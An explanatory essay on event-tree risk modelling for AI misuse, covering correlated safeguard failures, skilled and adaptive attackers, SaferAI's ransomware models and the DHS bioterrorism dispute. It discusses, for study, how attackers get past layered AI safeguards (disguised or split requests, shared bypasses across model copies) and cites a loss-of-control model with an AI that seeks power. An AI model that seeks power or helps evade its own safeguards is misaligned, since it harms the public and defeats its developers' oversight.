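# Adaptive Attackers and Correlated Failures in AI Event Trees

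## What an event tree assumes about its branches

An event tree is a diagram for estimating how often a particular harm will happen. It starts from one event that could lead to the harm, such as a pipe break in a nuclear reactor, and branches according to what happens next. For example, an emergency pump starts or fails to start, and an operator closes a valve or forgets to. Each path ends in an outcome. Analysts give every branch a probability, multiply the probabilities along each path to find how likely that path is, and add up the results for the paths that end in harm. The method is part of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates risk by listing accident or attack sequences and giving each a likelihood and a consequence.

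Engineers developed event trees for machinery, and people who assess the risks of AI have started to borrow them, partly because of regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define these methods. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a possible AI event tree. It begins when a company releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The branches then cover whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The end states range from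 minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

### The parts of a tree

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches into paths that each finish at an end state. *Event Trees*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidance on dam and levee safety, works through an example. A flood in a certain range has a probability of 90%. Given that flood, the dam has a 0.2% probability of failing in a particular way. Given that failure, one pattern of exposure among the people downstream has a probability of 60%. The path through all three has a probability of 0.9 × 0.002 × 0.6, or 0.108%. The branches leaving any one point must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities sum to one, which gives the analyst a quick check for mistakes.

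Most trees start from a frequency instead of a probability. A frequency is a count per unit of time, so unlike a probability, it has a unit and can be greater than one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Technology and Regulatory Perspectives* (2016), a training course for US reactor inspectors, lists estimates for the North Anna nuclear plant that vary widely, such as 1.35 per reactor per year for one common type of operating disturbance and one in 2,000 years for a large loss-of-coolant accident. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the branch probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the end state. Multiplying that frequency by the size of the consequence gives the risk, for example in deaths or dollars per year.

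The textbook chapter *Event trees* (Borrelli, 2015) describes the technique as "essentially invented for nuclear power plants". In the early 1960s, F. R. Farmer proposed judging a reactor's safety by the reliability of the equipment that limits the consequences of an accident. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) made the first large-scale use of event trees in 1975. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strengthened the case for the approach, and by 1983 the field had a manual, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide*.

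That manual contains a small tree for an imaginary reactor in which a pipe breaks. The tree branches on whether the protection system shuts the reactor down, whether emergency pump A injects coolant, whether pump B does, and whether the plant can remove the heat that the core still produces after shutdown. Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations, but the tree has only six paths, four of which end in damage. Even in this simple example, the earlier answers determine which later questions come up. Either pump is enough by itself, so pump B matters only if pump A fails. If the reactor fails to shut down, the analysts assume damage and ask nothing further.

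### The product rule and the independence shortcut

The multiplication rests on a rule of probability that holds for any events at all. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

It follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is the share of the cases with A that also have B, that is, P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two events. Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step gives the rule for three, and so on for a path of any length. (If some step has probability zero, so does the whole path.)

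Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. P(B given A) is then P(B), and if C is likewise unaffected by A and B together, the rule simplifies to P(A) × P(B) × P(C). When the events are not independent, this formula can be wrong by a fair amount, even with ordinary probabilities. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission course, A has a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.2. If they were independent, both would happen 12% of the time, but they happen together 16% of the time. The correct branch probability for B after A is therefore 0.16 divided by 0.6, or about 27%, rather than 20%.

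Each branch of an event tree is conditional on the answers before it, so the events need not be independent. Descriptions of event trees often get this wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis*, a guidance page for safety engineers, correctly describes the branches as conditional but later lists "All events are assumed to be independent" as a disadvantage. Iddir (2012), in *The event tree*, advises engineers to leave non-independent barriers out of the tree because the method "assumes that barriers do not have common modes or causes of failure".

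These statements misdescribe the method. The Bureau of Reclamation defines a branch probability as the probability of an event conditioned on the events to its left in the tree, so multiplying the probabilities along a path is exact however strongly the events depend on each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise writes one of its risk estimates as a product of conditional probabilities and notes that the expression "requires no independence assumption".

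The statements do fairly describe what analysts often do, though. Conditional probabilities are hard to obtain. An analyst usually has a failure rate for each component by itself, from a database or a test, and the easy thing is to write that number on the branch. Doing so assumes independence, usually without saying so. For an engineer who has only stand-alone failure rates, Iddir's advice to include only the barriers for which those rates are valid is reasonable. But a tree can handle dependence if the analyst puts conditional probabilities on the branches instead.

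A Nuclear Regulatory Commission training exercise shows why a system's stand-alone failure rate can be badly off in an event tree. The same electrical system powers a reactor's emergency cooling and the sprays that protect its containment building. Each may have a low failure rate on its own. But if the cooling has failed because the power is out, the sprays are certain to fail too, so their stand-alone failure rate doesn't apply on that path.

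Specialists also make this error. The Bureau of Reclamation lists it among the challenges of estimating detailed trees. In its example of a dam eroding from the inside, the analyst has to judge whether erosion will continue, assuming that a flaw exists and erosion has already begun, however improbable both are. Zielinski's review of event trees in dam safety singles out misreading the dependencies between failures with a shared cause as a particularly important mistake. The effect varies by case, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 manual puts the possible error in a reactor study at "many orders of magnitude", usually an underestimate of risk, because dependence tends to make failures coincide.

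Touzet and colleagues find that the literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between the probabilities it combines, and Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about some of the simpler models in cybersecurity. Touzet and colleagues cite a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that accounts for such dependencies by multiplying the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. But the last term still has to be estimated for the people who would actually misuse the model. A figure based on average users would ignore the dependence between misuse and harm.

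### A hypothetical tree for AI misuse

A small example makes it easier to see where the shortcut enters. All of its numbers are hypothetical, and round for convenience.

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse an AI model for some serious crime. Each attempt is an initiating event. Three safeguards, meaning measures that stop or deter misuse, stand in the way. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The second is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. The third is account review, which bans suspicious users before they get what they came for. Each safeguard misses 10% of attempts, and an attempt that passes all three has a 5% chance of causing harm. If the safeguards fail independently, the year looks like this:

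| Step | Attempts reaching it | Attempts ending there | Attempts going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Classifier | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Account review | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0.95 without harm, 0.05 with harm | none |

One attempt a year passes all three safeguards, causing an average of 0.05 harms a year, or one every twenty years. The end states add up to the original 1,000 attempts.

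The assumption is in the second and third rows. A developer who tests the classifier by itself on a broad sample of misuse attempts might well find that it misses 10% of them. But the tree needs the classifier's miss rate on the 100 attempts that got past refusal training. Those 100 are a selected group, and there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble the 900 that failed. The 5% at the end has the same problem, since it should apply to people capable of beating three safeguards.

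Assuming independence also makes it easy to produce a reassuringly low estimate. Adding a fourth safeguard with a 10% miss rate, again assumed to be independent, lowers the estimate to 0.005 harms a year, even if the new safeguard catches nothing that the other three miss. The Bureau of Reclamation cautions against event trees in which adding branches is enough to lower the estimated risk.

### Attackers who respond and copies that share a flaw

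For AI, independence can fail in two ways. The first is that attackers, unlike pumps, can observe the defences, learn from failures and choose targets and methods accordingly. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing emails. A naive model treats every phishing attempt as independent with the same odds of success, but attackers use what they learn from the first hundred failures to design the next attempt. The model therefore understates the chance that one eventually gets through. In the hypothetical tree, the 10% miss rates would then apply only to a given set of attackers at a given time, and could change as those attackers learn. The 1,000 attempts a year could also change if word spreads that a safeguard is weak. Nuclear security has long had to plan for intelligent attackers, and does so partly through a design-basis threat, an official description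 of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat.

The other way is common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason, and it doesn't require an adaptive attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists design deficiencies, manufacturing defects and maintenance errors among the usual reasons. It treats such failures as important because they defeat redundancy. A second pump adds little protection if both pumps have the same manufacturing defect. Reactor engineers measure the problem with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. AI models are an extreme case because a developer may run millions of identical copies of one model, so a request that gets round refusal training in one copy will probably work in the others. Safeguards can share a flaw as well. If the developer builds the classifier from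 the same model it is supposed to protect, a disguised request that fools one may also fool the other.

A flaw that many copies share can affect how harms are spread over time as well as their average number. If harms arrive independently and at a steady rate, an average of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5% chance of at least one harm in any given year and a 63% chance over twenty years. A flaw that surfaces on average once in four hundred years and causes twenty harms at once would produce the same average, but a developer could watch the system for decades without seeing any sign of the risk.

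## Setting each branch's probability given the earlier ones

In the hypothetical tree, 0.1% of attempts get past all three safeguards if the safeguards fail independently. But attackers differ in skill, and someone who has talked a model out of refusing is probably better than average at fooling a classifier too.

### A mix of skilled and unskilled attackers

Suppose that 5% of the 1,000 attempts a year come from skilled attackers, who beat each safeguard with probability 0.8. The other 95% come from people who beat each one with probability 0.063. For any given attacker, let the three safeguards fail independently. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, since 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 comes to about 0.10. A developer who tested the safeguards one at a time would see no difference from the original tree. The year as a whole, however, now looks like this:

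| Stage | Skilled | Others | All attempts | Branch probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | |
| Past refusal training | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Past the classifier | 32 | 3.8 | 35.8 | 0.36 |
| Past account review | 25.6 | 0.2 | 25.8 | 0.72 |

About 2.6% of attempts pass all three safeguards. If 5% of those cause harm, as before, the expected number of harms rises from 0.05 to about 1.3 a year.

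The mix of attackers changes from one safeguard to the next, while the safeguards themselves get no worse. Refusal training stops most unskilled attackers and few skilled ones, so skilled attackers make up 40% of the attempts that reach the classifier and 89% of those that reach account review. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would stop nine-tenths of attempts in a stand-alone test, but only about a fifth of the attempts that get past the first three.

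The size of the original tree's error depends on how often the same attackers can beat all three safeguards, which separate tests can't reveal. If only 1% of attackers were skilled, and the rest were slightly better than before so that each miss rate stayed at 10%, about 0.6% of attempts would get through and cause 0.3 harms a year. Three miss rates of 10% are compatible with any combined rate from zero, if no attacker can beat all three safeguards, to 10%, if the same attackers beat every one. The number of harms could therefore be anywhere from zero to five a year.

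An analyst can correct the tree by writing 0.10, 0.36 and 0.72 on its branches, or by adding a branch at the start for the attacker's skill and using 0.8 in one half of the tree and 0.063 in the other. Both methods give 2.6%. Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005) suggest something similar for reactor staff in *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If crews differ significantly in experience, the analyst can treat an error as two events, with one probability for the less experienced crew and another for the more experienced crew.

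Splitting the tree is often easier, since a developer could measure the two pass rates in separate tests with skilled and unskilled people. But it accounts only for the factor the analyst thought of, and would miss a flaw the classifier shares with the model it protects.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to estimate such probabilities for AI misuse. It comes from SaferAI, the organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' work, and models nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur diverts a company's invoice payments by email. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large power utilities, and espionage by a state agency. Each scenario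 fixes the attacker's level on a five-point scale from the research organisation RAND.

In every scenario, the expected damage per year is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. SaferAI breaks the probability of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if all of them succeed.

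For ransomware against smaller companies by attackers who get no real help from AI, SaferAI estimates a probability of 100% for two preparatory steps, scouting for targets and acquiring tools.

| Step | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in through a public-facing application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
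| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files and disabling recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. If ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes $0.8 million of damage, the total comes to about $102 million a year.

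Even here, the factors are not entirely separate. There is hardly any data on failed attacks, so one of SaferAI's estimates of the number of attempts divides the number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, which gives 350 attempts per group. Using the 6.4% success rate that the model eventually produces would give roughly 550. SaferAI settled on 200, mainly because of how many attacks a ten-person group could plausibly carry out, but anyone who revises the success rate should also revisit the number of attempts.

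### Conditioning on the previous step alone

By the product rule, the probability of each step should be conditional on the success of all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues start from this rule and then shorten it. They ask experts for

P(step i succeeds, given that step i − 1 succeeded and that the AI's benchmark score is B)

The score comes from one of two sets of hacking tasks and represents how capable the attackers' AI is. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning each step on the previous one is equivalent to conditioning it on all earlier steps when calculating the overall chance of success, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether.

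Because one failure ends the attack, analysts don't have to estimate how attackers would do at later steps after failing an earlier one, which removes most of the possible combinations. They still have to estimate the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded, because a long run of successes is stronger evidence of skill than a single success.

In the skilled-attacker example, only 36% of attackers who can beat the classifier can also beat account review, counting those whom refusal training would have stopped. Among attackers who can beat both refusal training and the classifier, 72% can beat account review. Conditioning only on the previous safeguard therefore gives 0.10 × 0.36 × 0.36, or 1.3%, which is half the correct figure. With nine such safeguards in a row, this method's estimate would be about 250 times too low. The steps in the ransomware model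 have success probabilities well above 10%, so the error there would be far smaller.

The shortcut works if "the previous step succeeded" means that every step so far has succeeded. That reading is natural when nobody can attempt a step without completing the one before. It is less natural for cyber attacks because, as Murray and colleagues themselves point out, the tactics need not occur in the listed order and an attacker may use one of them several times. Sandia National Laboratories lists having to fix the order of events in advance as a limitation of ordinary event trees. The shortcut would also work if the earlier successes added no information beyond the latest one, but differences in skill violate that independence assumption.

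SaferAI's written reasons for the ransomware estimates suggest that the team had the whole path in mind. The 65% estimate for spreading to other machines assumes that the attacker already has higher privileges, which come two steps earlier. The 90% estimate for collecting data also assumes those privileges. So the 6.4% may be reasonable even though the formula, taken literally, is not. Asking experts to assume that all earlier steps have succeeded, rather than only the previous one, would fix the problem without requiring more estimates.

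Murray and colleagues add that conditioning on the benchmark score helps capture dependence between steps. This is right for dependence that comes from the AI, since a model that is good at finding software flaws will probably help at several points in an attack. Fixing the attacker's level in each scenario helps capture dependence that comes from skill, much like the extra branch at the start of the three-safeguard tree. Attackers at the same level still vary, and that variation could be large.

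### Alternative routes and disagreeing experts

Some steps can succeed in more than one way. An attacker might gain higher privileges by exploiting an unpatched flaw or by stealing passwords. For cases where either of two techniques, A or B, is enough, SaferAI uses the formula

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

and notes that it applies to independent techniques. The general formula subtracts P(A and B) instead. Here a mistaken assumption of independence errs in the opposite direction. If two techniques each work for 10% of attackers, independence implies that 19% can use at least one. With the same mix of skilled and unskilled attackers as before, 3.6% can use both, so only 16.4% can use at least one. When skill links the techniques, then, assuming independence overstates the attackers' chances where any technique will do, and understates them where every step has to succeed. A model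 that contains both kinds of step could be wrong either way, even before it allows for attackers who switch route after seeing the defences.

The estimates can also introduce dependence, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. SaferAI combines the experts' views by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the factors many thousands of times. In each run, it picks one expert and takes every factor from that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert puts all three miss rates in a tree at 5% and another puts them all at 15%. Drawing each rate from a randomly chosen expert would give an average combined rate of 0.1%. Using one expert per run gives 0.175%, because the pessimist's high figures stay together. This is a sensible precaution, but it only accounts for dependence in the experts' estimates. Differences in attackers' skill would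 still make the branches dependent even if every expert agreed.

### The experts and their simulated colleagues

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. In two rounds, with a discussion in between, they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly difficult benchmark tasks. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each specialist. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI got its estimates by prompting a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts.

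Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the five personas may have been too similar, which seems likely because one model played all of them.

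The agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but only nine people's judgement supports it, since no data link benchmark scores to success in real attacks. The total multiplies all the factors together, so moderate disagreements about several of them can compound. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were more than ten times the language model's. For ransomware with the AI available in late 2025, the simulated experts' own figures implied yearly damage of between $9 million (5th percentile) and $1.7 billion (95th percentile).

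Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their models' exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and seeing whether they are rising or falling. Attackers, defenders and police all adapt to one another, so the models would need constant updating. Murray and colleagues also leave out any new defences, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Each step in the models either succeeds or fails, so a break-in that leaves clues for the victim counts the same as one that leaves none, even though the clues make later steps harder.

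The most important omission for AI developers is their own safeguards. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because at the time of its work determined people could still get around the safeguards of leading models. Murray and colleagues propose adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets access. This would bring back the problem in the three-safeguard tree. People who can beat a developer's safeguards by themselves are probably also better than average at hacking, so the probabilities of the later steps would have to go up. There would be less reason to raise them if the attackers used a bypass that somebody else had found and shared.

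### Coarse bands and independent barriers

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that analysts can calculate AI risk from the failure rates of a system's parts. An engineer can do this for a power grid by combining known rates for generators, transformers and transmission lines. But a neural network doesn't divide into components in the same way, and an AI system may develop ways of failing that nobody put in the tree. They therefore recommend placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly an order of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

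Touzet and colleagues cite a formula for likelihood that uses conditional probabilities of capability, misuse and harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, contrast it with SaferAI's practice of estimating every step in a sequence. The formula has no separate terms for individual safeguards, so the assessor has to judge their combined effect as part of the probability of misuse or of harm.

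This avoids the temptation to multiply stand-alone miss rates, though an assessor could still do so when choosing a band. Broad bands would then offer limited protection. In the three-safeguard tree, assuming independence gives 0.1%, while the correct answer is 2.6%. These differ by more than a factor of ten, so the assessor would probably choose the wrong band.

A model from June 2026 instead assumes outright that barriers are independent. It is a bowtie diagram, which has a central event, a fault tree on the left for its causes and an event tree on the right for its consequences. The central event is humanity losing control of advanced AI by 2070, which the authors estimate has a 12.8% probability. The authors list six threats, such as an AI that gathers power and resources for itself, and assign two or three preventive barriers to each. They multiply the probability of each threat by the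 failure probabilities of its barriers, then add up the six results.

Dependence makes a considerable difference when barriers are this weak. A fairly typical set of inputs to the model is a threat with a probability of 15% and three barriers that each fail half the time. The probability that the threat occurs and gets through is 1.9% if the barriers fail independently and 7.5% if they all fail together.

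Some barriers also appear more than once. Techniques for keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions guard against three of the six threats, and so do limits on computing power and model size. A general failure of alignment techniques would weaken the defence against all three threats at once, but the simulation draws a separate random value for each appearance, so high and low draws tend to cancel out. This helps explain why the model's 90% range is only 11.3% to 14.4%, while the expert estimates the authors cite for the same question run from 5% to 80%. The authors acknowledge that independent barriers don't fully capture correlated failures, but they still present the narrow range as a sign of consistency.

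### Minimum values for combined human errors

Nuclear analysts face a similar problem when a path includes several mistakes by a reactor's operators. If three mistakes each have a probability of 0.01, multiplying them gives one in a million, and analysts may drop the path as negligible. The NRC guide warns against doing this without checking whether the mistakes are connected. They may be connected if, for example, the same crew is responsible for them, the actions are close together in time, or the actions rely on the same procedures or instruments.

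The stronger the connection, the higher the probability of the next mistake should be. Under the guide, it should be three to ten times the independent value for low to moderate dependence, 0.1 to 0.5 for high dependence, more than 0.5 for very high dependence, and 1 for complete dependence. On that scale, the classifier's 0.36 in the skilled-attacker example would count as high dependence, and account review's 0.72 as very high.

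The guide also suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors on a path should not fall below about 0.00001, or one in 100,000, unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. This is because something outside the model, such as an operator having a heart attack, could always defeat several actions at once. In early, rough calculations, the minimum for errors made in responding to an accident is much higher, at about 0.05.

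*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) finds that analysts have often treated the floor as an absolute limit, although it may have been meant as a prompt to look for missed connections. Neither 0.00001 nor the looser 0.000001 that some later guidance allows has any particular technical basis. Applying a floor everywhere can also distort the results. If two paths differ only in their last human error and the analyst raises both to 0.00001, their sum counts the same event, such as an operator's heart attack, twice. A path with four or five chances to recover may also look as dangerous as one with two or three. The paper recommends leaving the floor out of the main estimate, applying it in a separate sensitivity test, and examining the responsible paths in detail if the test would change the decision.

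The nuclear floor of 0.001% would be of little use for AI safeguards. The estimate for the three-safeguard tree, assuming independence, was 0.1%. That was about 26 times too low, but the floor would not have raised it because it was already a hundred times higher than the floor. If five safeguards with miss rates of 10% each were independent, 0.001% of attempts would get past all of them, which is exactly the floor. With the mix of skilled and unskilled attackers, 1.6% would.

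The justification doesn't carry over well either. Reactor operators want to prevent the accident, and the floor allows for rare misfortunes that might stop them. With AI safeguards, the main worry is that people are deliberately searching for a way to defeat them all at once. The combined miss rate might be tiny until someone finds a shared bypass, after which it could be close to 100% for everybody who has it. No fixed minimum can describe both situations.

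A floor could still work well for AI as a sensitivity test. Raising the combined miss rate in the original tree from 0.1% to, say, 1% would increase the expected harms from 0.05 to 0.5 a year. The 1% would be as arbitrary as the nuclear figure. But a developer that would accept 0.05 harms a year and not 0.5 would learn that its decision depends on the safeguards failing independently, and that it needs to test them together before relying on the lower number.

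## Modelling attackers who choose after seeing the defences

Skilled attackers in the three-safeguard tree were more likely than others to get through, but they had no choices to make. Every attacker met the same safeguards in the same order, and strengthening one would not have sent anyone elsewhere. Real attackers can look at the defences and switch to another target or method, or wait for a better moment. The probability of a particular attack therefore depends on the defences and on what the attackers know and want.

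Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate by testing a thousand pumps and counting the failures, then put the result on a branch of the event tree. Publishing that rate doesn't change it, and neither does making another part of the reactor safer. Analysts could count past attacks in the same way, but the result would hold only while attackers had the same options and information as before. A new defence changes those options, and analysts often estimate the risk in order to choose new defences.

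### The dispute over bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran into this problem with its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in 2006 after a presidential directive called for regular assessments to guide biodefence spending. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk that terrorists would use them against the United States. Its event tree started with how often terrorist groups begin an attack. Later branches covered their choice of agent and target, and intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of those choices. In a briefing for outside reviewers, which DHS (2008) later released, the contractor Battelle called the move from nuclear accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

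The reviewers, a committee of the National Research Council (part of the US National Academies), disagreed. In 2008 they advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. They complained of mathematical mistakes and of disease models more detailed than the data could support. More basically, they objected that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events. In their view, the probability that a terrorist chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and analysts should work it out from what terrorists want, what they can afford and what they can see of US defences. (Another National Academies committee took a similar view of security at nuclear weapons sites in 2011.) The reviewers also wanted to drop the part of the tree that dealt with repeated attacks, because they thought a first attack would change every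 assumption in the model.

DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a review of the committee's draft. It said that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when estimating probabilities, and that one committee member had accepted at a meeting that analysts could do this. The department also thought the committee's alternative was unrealistic, because an attacker who always picks the most damaging option has to know which one that is. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling work, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS had no data on those.

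This is a fair objection to any model with an all-knowing attacker. But the analysts' probabilities, however much thought went into them, were fixed, so they would not change if the government stockpiled a vaccine against one of the agents.

DHS also commissioned two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll seven leading experts. Five agreed that event trees are useful for studying terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on them alone and wanted to add other methods. The experts did not necessarily know the DHS assessment, so the poll was about event trees in general, not the department's use of them.

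The two analysts then wrote a fuller defence with the manager of the DHS assessment and others. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, use a common formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequences

They accept that attackers adapt, and propose estimating probabilities from a baseline of current defences, motives and capabilities, then reassessing them when the defences change. They argue that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning a judgement about terrorists and conditioning one about machines. They also point out that governments already act on intelligence about attackers' plans, and that expressing it in words instead of numbers can mislead. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility".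 Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had 65% in mind, but the State Department took the phrase to mean a good deal less, and the other authors' figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

### Estimates that affect the attack

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, who had both served on the committee, replied the following year in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They dispute the claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for machines, beginning with attackers who can find out what the defender's experts think.

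Suppose the experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard to carry out. The attacker would then choose the third, and learning of the ranking would have made it wrong, because the top two attacks would now have a probability of zero.

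Another attacker, with little idea of what would work, might carry out whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, because whichever attack the experts put at the top is the one that happens, and they would predict it just as well by ranking the attacks at random. The same ranking could be self-defeating with one attacker and self-fulfilling with another, and the experts could not tell which to expect from their knowledge of the attacks alone.

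The formula's second factor, the probability of success given an attack, also depends on how the attacker decides when to attack. Brown and Cox imagine someone who attacks only when the chance of success that day is high enough. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability 0.9 on one day in ten and 0.1 on the other nine. An attacker who picks days at random succeeds 18% of the time, while one who waits for a good day attacks less often but succeeds 90% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't work out the success rate from them alone.

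### An attacker who does research first

Keeping the risk assessment secret doesn't remove the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds.

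Without further information, the attacker will choose B. An analyst would give B a probability of one and recommend defending heavily against it. That saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000, lives in expectation, compared with 480,000 for splitting the defence. The recommendation is correct if the attacker can't learn anything useful before attacking.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, but can't do the same for A. There is a 60% chance that the research shows B will succeed, in which case the attacker uses it. There is a 40% chance that it shows B will fail, in which case the attacker tries A and succeeds 30% of the time. The lives saved are now:

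- Defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting is better by 36,000 lives, even though neither plan has become easier or deadlier and the defender's original figures were accurate. The mistake was to predict the attacker's choice from what the defender knows now instead of what the attacker may know later.

Brown and Cox list three possibilities, depending on what research the attacker can do:

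| Attacker's research | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 0 | 1 |
| Reveals whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reveals whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the attacker uses A if it will work, and B if only B will work. The remaining 28% is the chance that neither will work, in which case the attacker does not attack. All three rows are consistent with everything the defender knows.

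The chance of a successful attack is 72% if the attacker can research B or both plans, and only 60% if no useful research is possible. Useful research by the attacker therefore makes the defender worse off here, unless failed attacks also do harm. Brown and Cox suggest that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row, because a well-informed attacker abandons some attacks, but the abandoned attacks are the ones that would have failed.

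The attacker in this example doesn't react to the defences, because they reduce deaths and the attacker doesn't care how many people die. Concentrating the defences on B would be much worse against an attacker who could see them and wanted to kill as many people as possible. Even without research, that attacker would switch to the undefended plan A and kill an expected 300,000 people. If the defences were split, the attacker's best option would be B, with 120,000 expected deaths.

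### Success rates that hide who is attacking

An analyst might hope to avoid guesswork by using records of past attacks. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical set of records in which attack A seems about four times as likely to succeed as attack B, although B works better for every kind of attacker:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
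| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Elite attackers mostly use A and ordinary attackers mostly use B, so the totals reflect the difference in skill more than the difference between the attacks. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A. If all 1,100 A users then switch to B, and succeed at the same rates as existing B users of the same skill level, they will succeed about 919 times instead of 505.

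That prediction depends heavily on the eleven elite attackers who tried B. They may have chosen it only when they saw an unusually good opening, and there may not be enough such openings for another thousand. Some explanation like this seems likely, since elite attackers would otherwise seem to have little reason to favour A, unless it does more damage. Even so, a developer that ranks ways of misusing its AI model by how often they have worked may partly be ranking the people who use them. Separating skilled from unskilled attackers, as in the three-safeguard tree, would show how much of a method's success comes from the skill of its users.

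### How switching reduces the value of a safeguard

A small hypothetical calculation shows how much an assumption about attackers' choices can matter. Suppose people have two ways of getting harmful help from an AI model. They can disguise the request, which works with probability 0.001, or break it into innocent-looking pieces, which works with probability 0.0008. At present, 80% of attempts use disguise and 20% use pieces. The developer finds a way to cut the success rate of disguise to 0.0001. For every 10,000 attempts, the number of successes is:

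| Assumption | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80/20 split stays the same | 9.6 | 2.4 | 75% |
| Attackers always use the better route | 10 | 8 | 20% |

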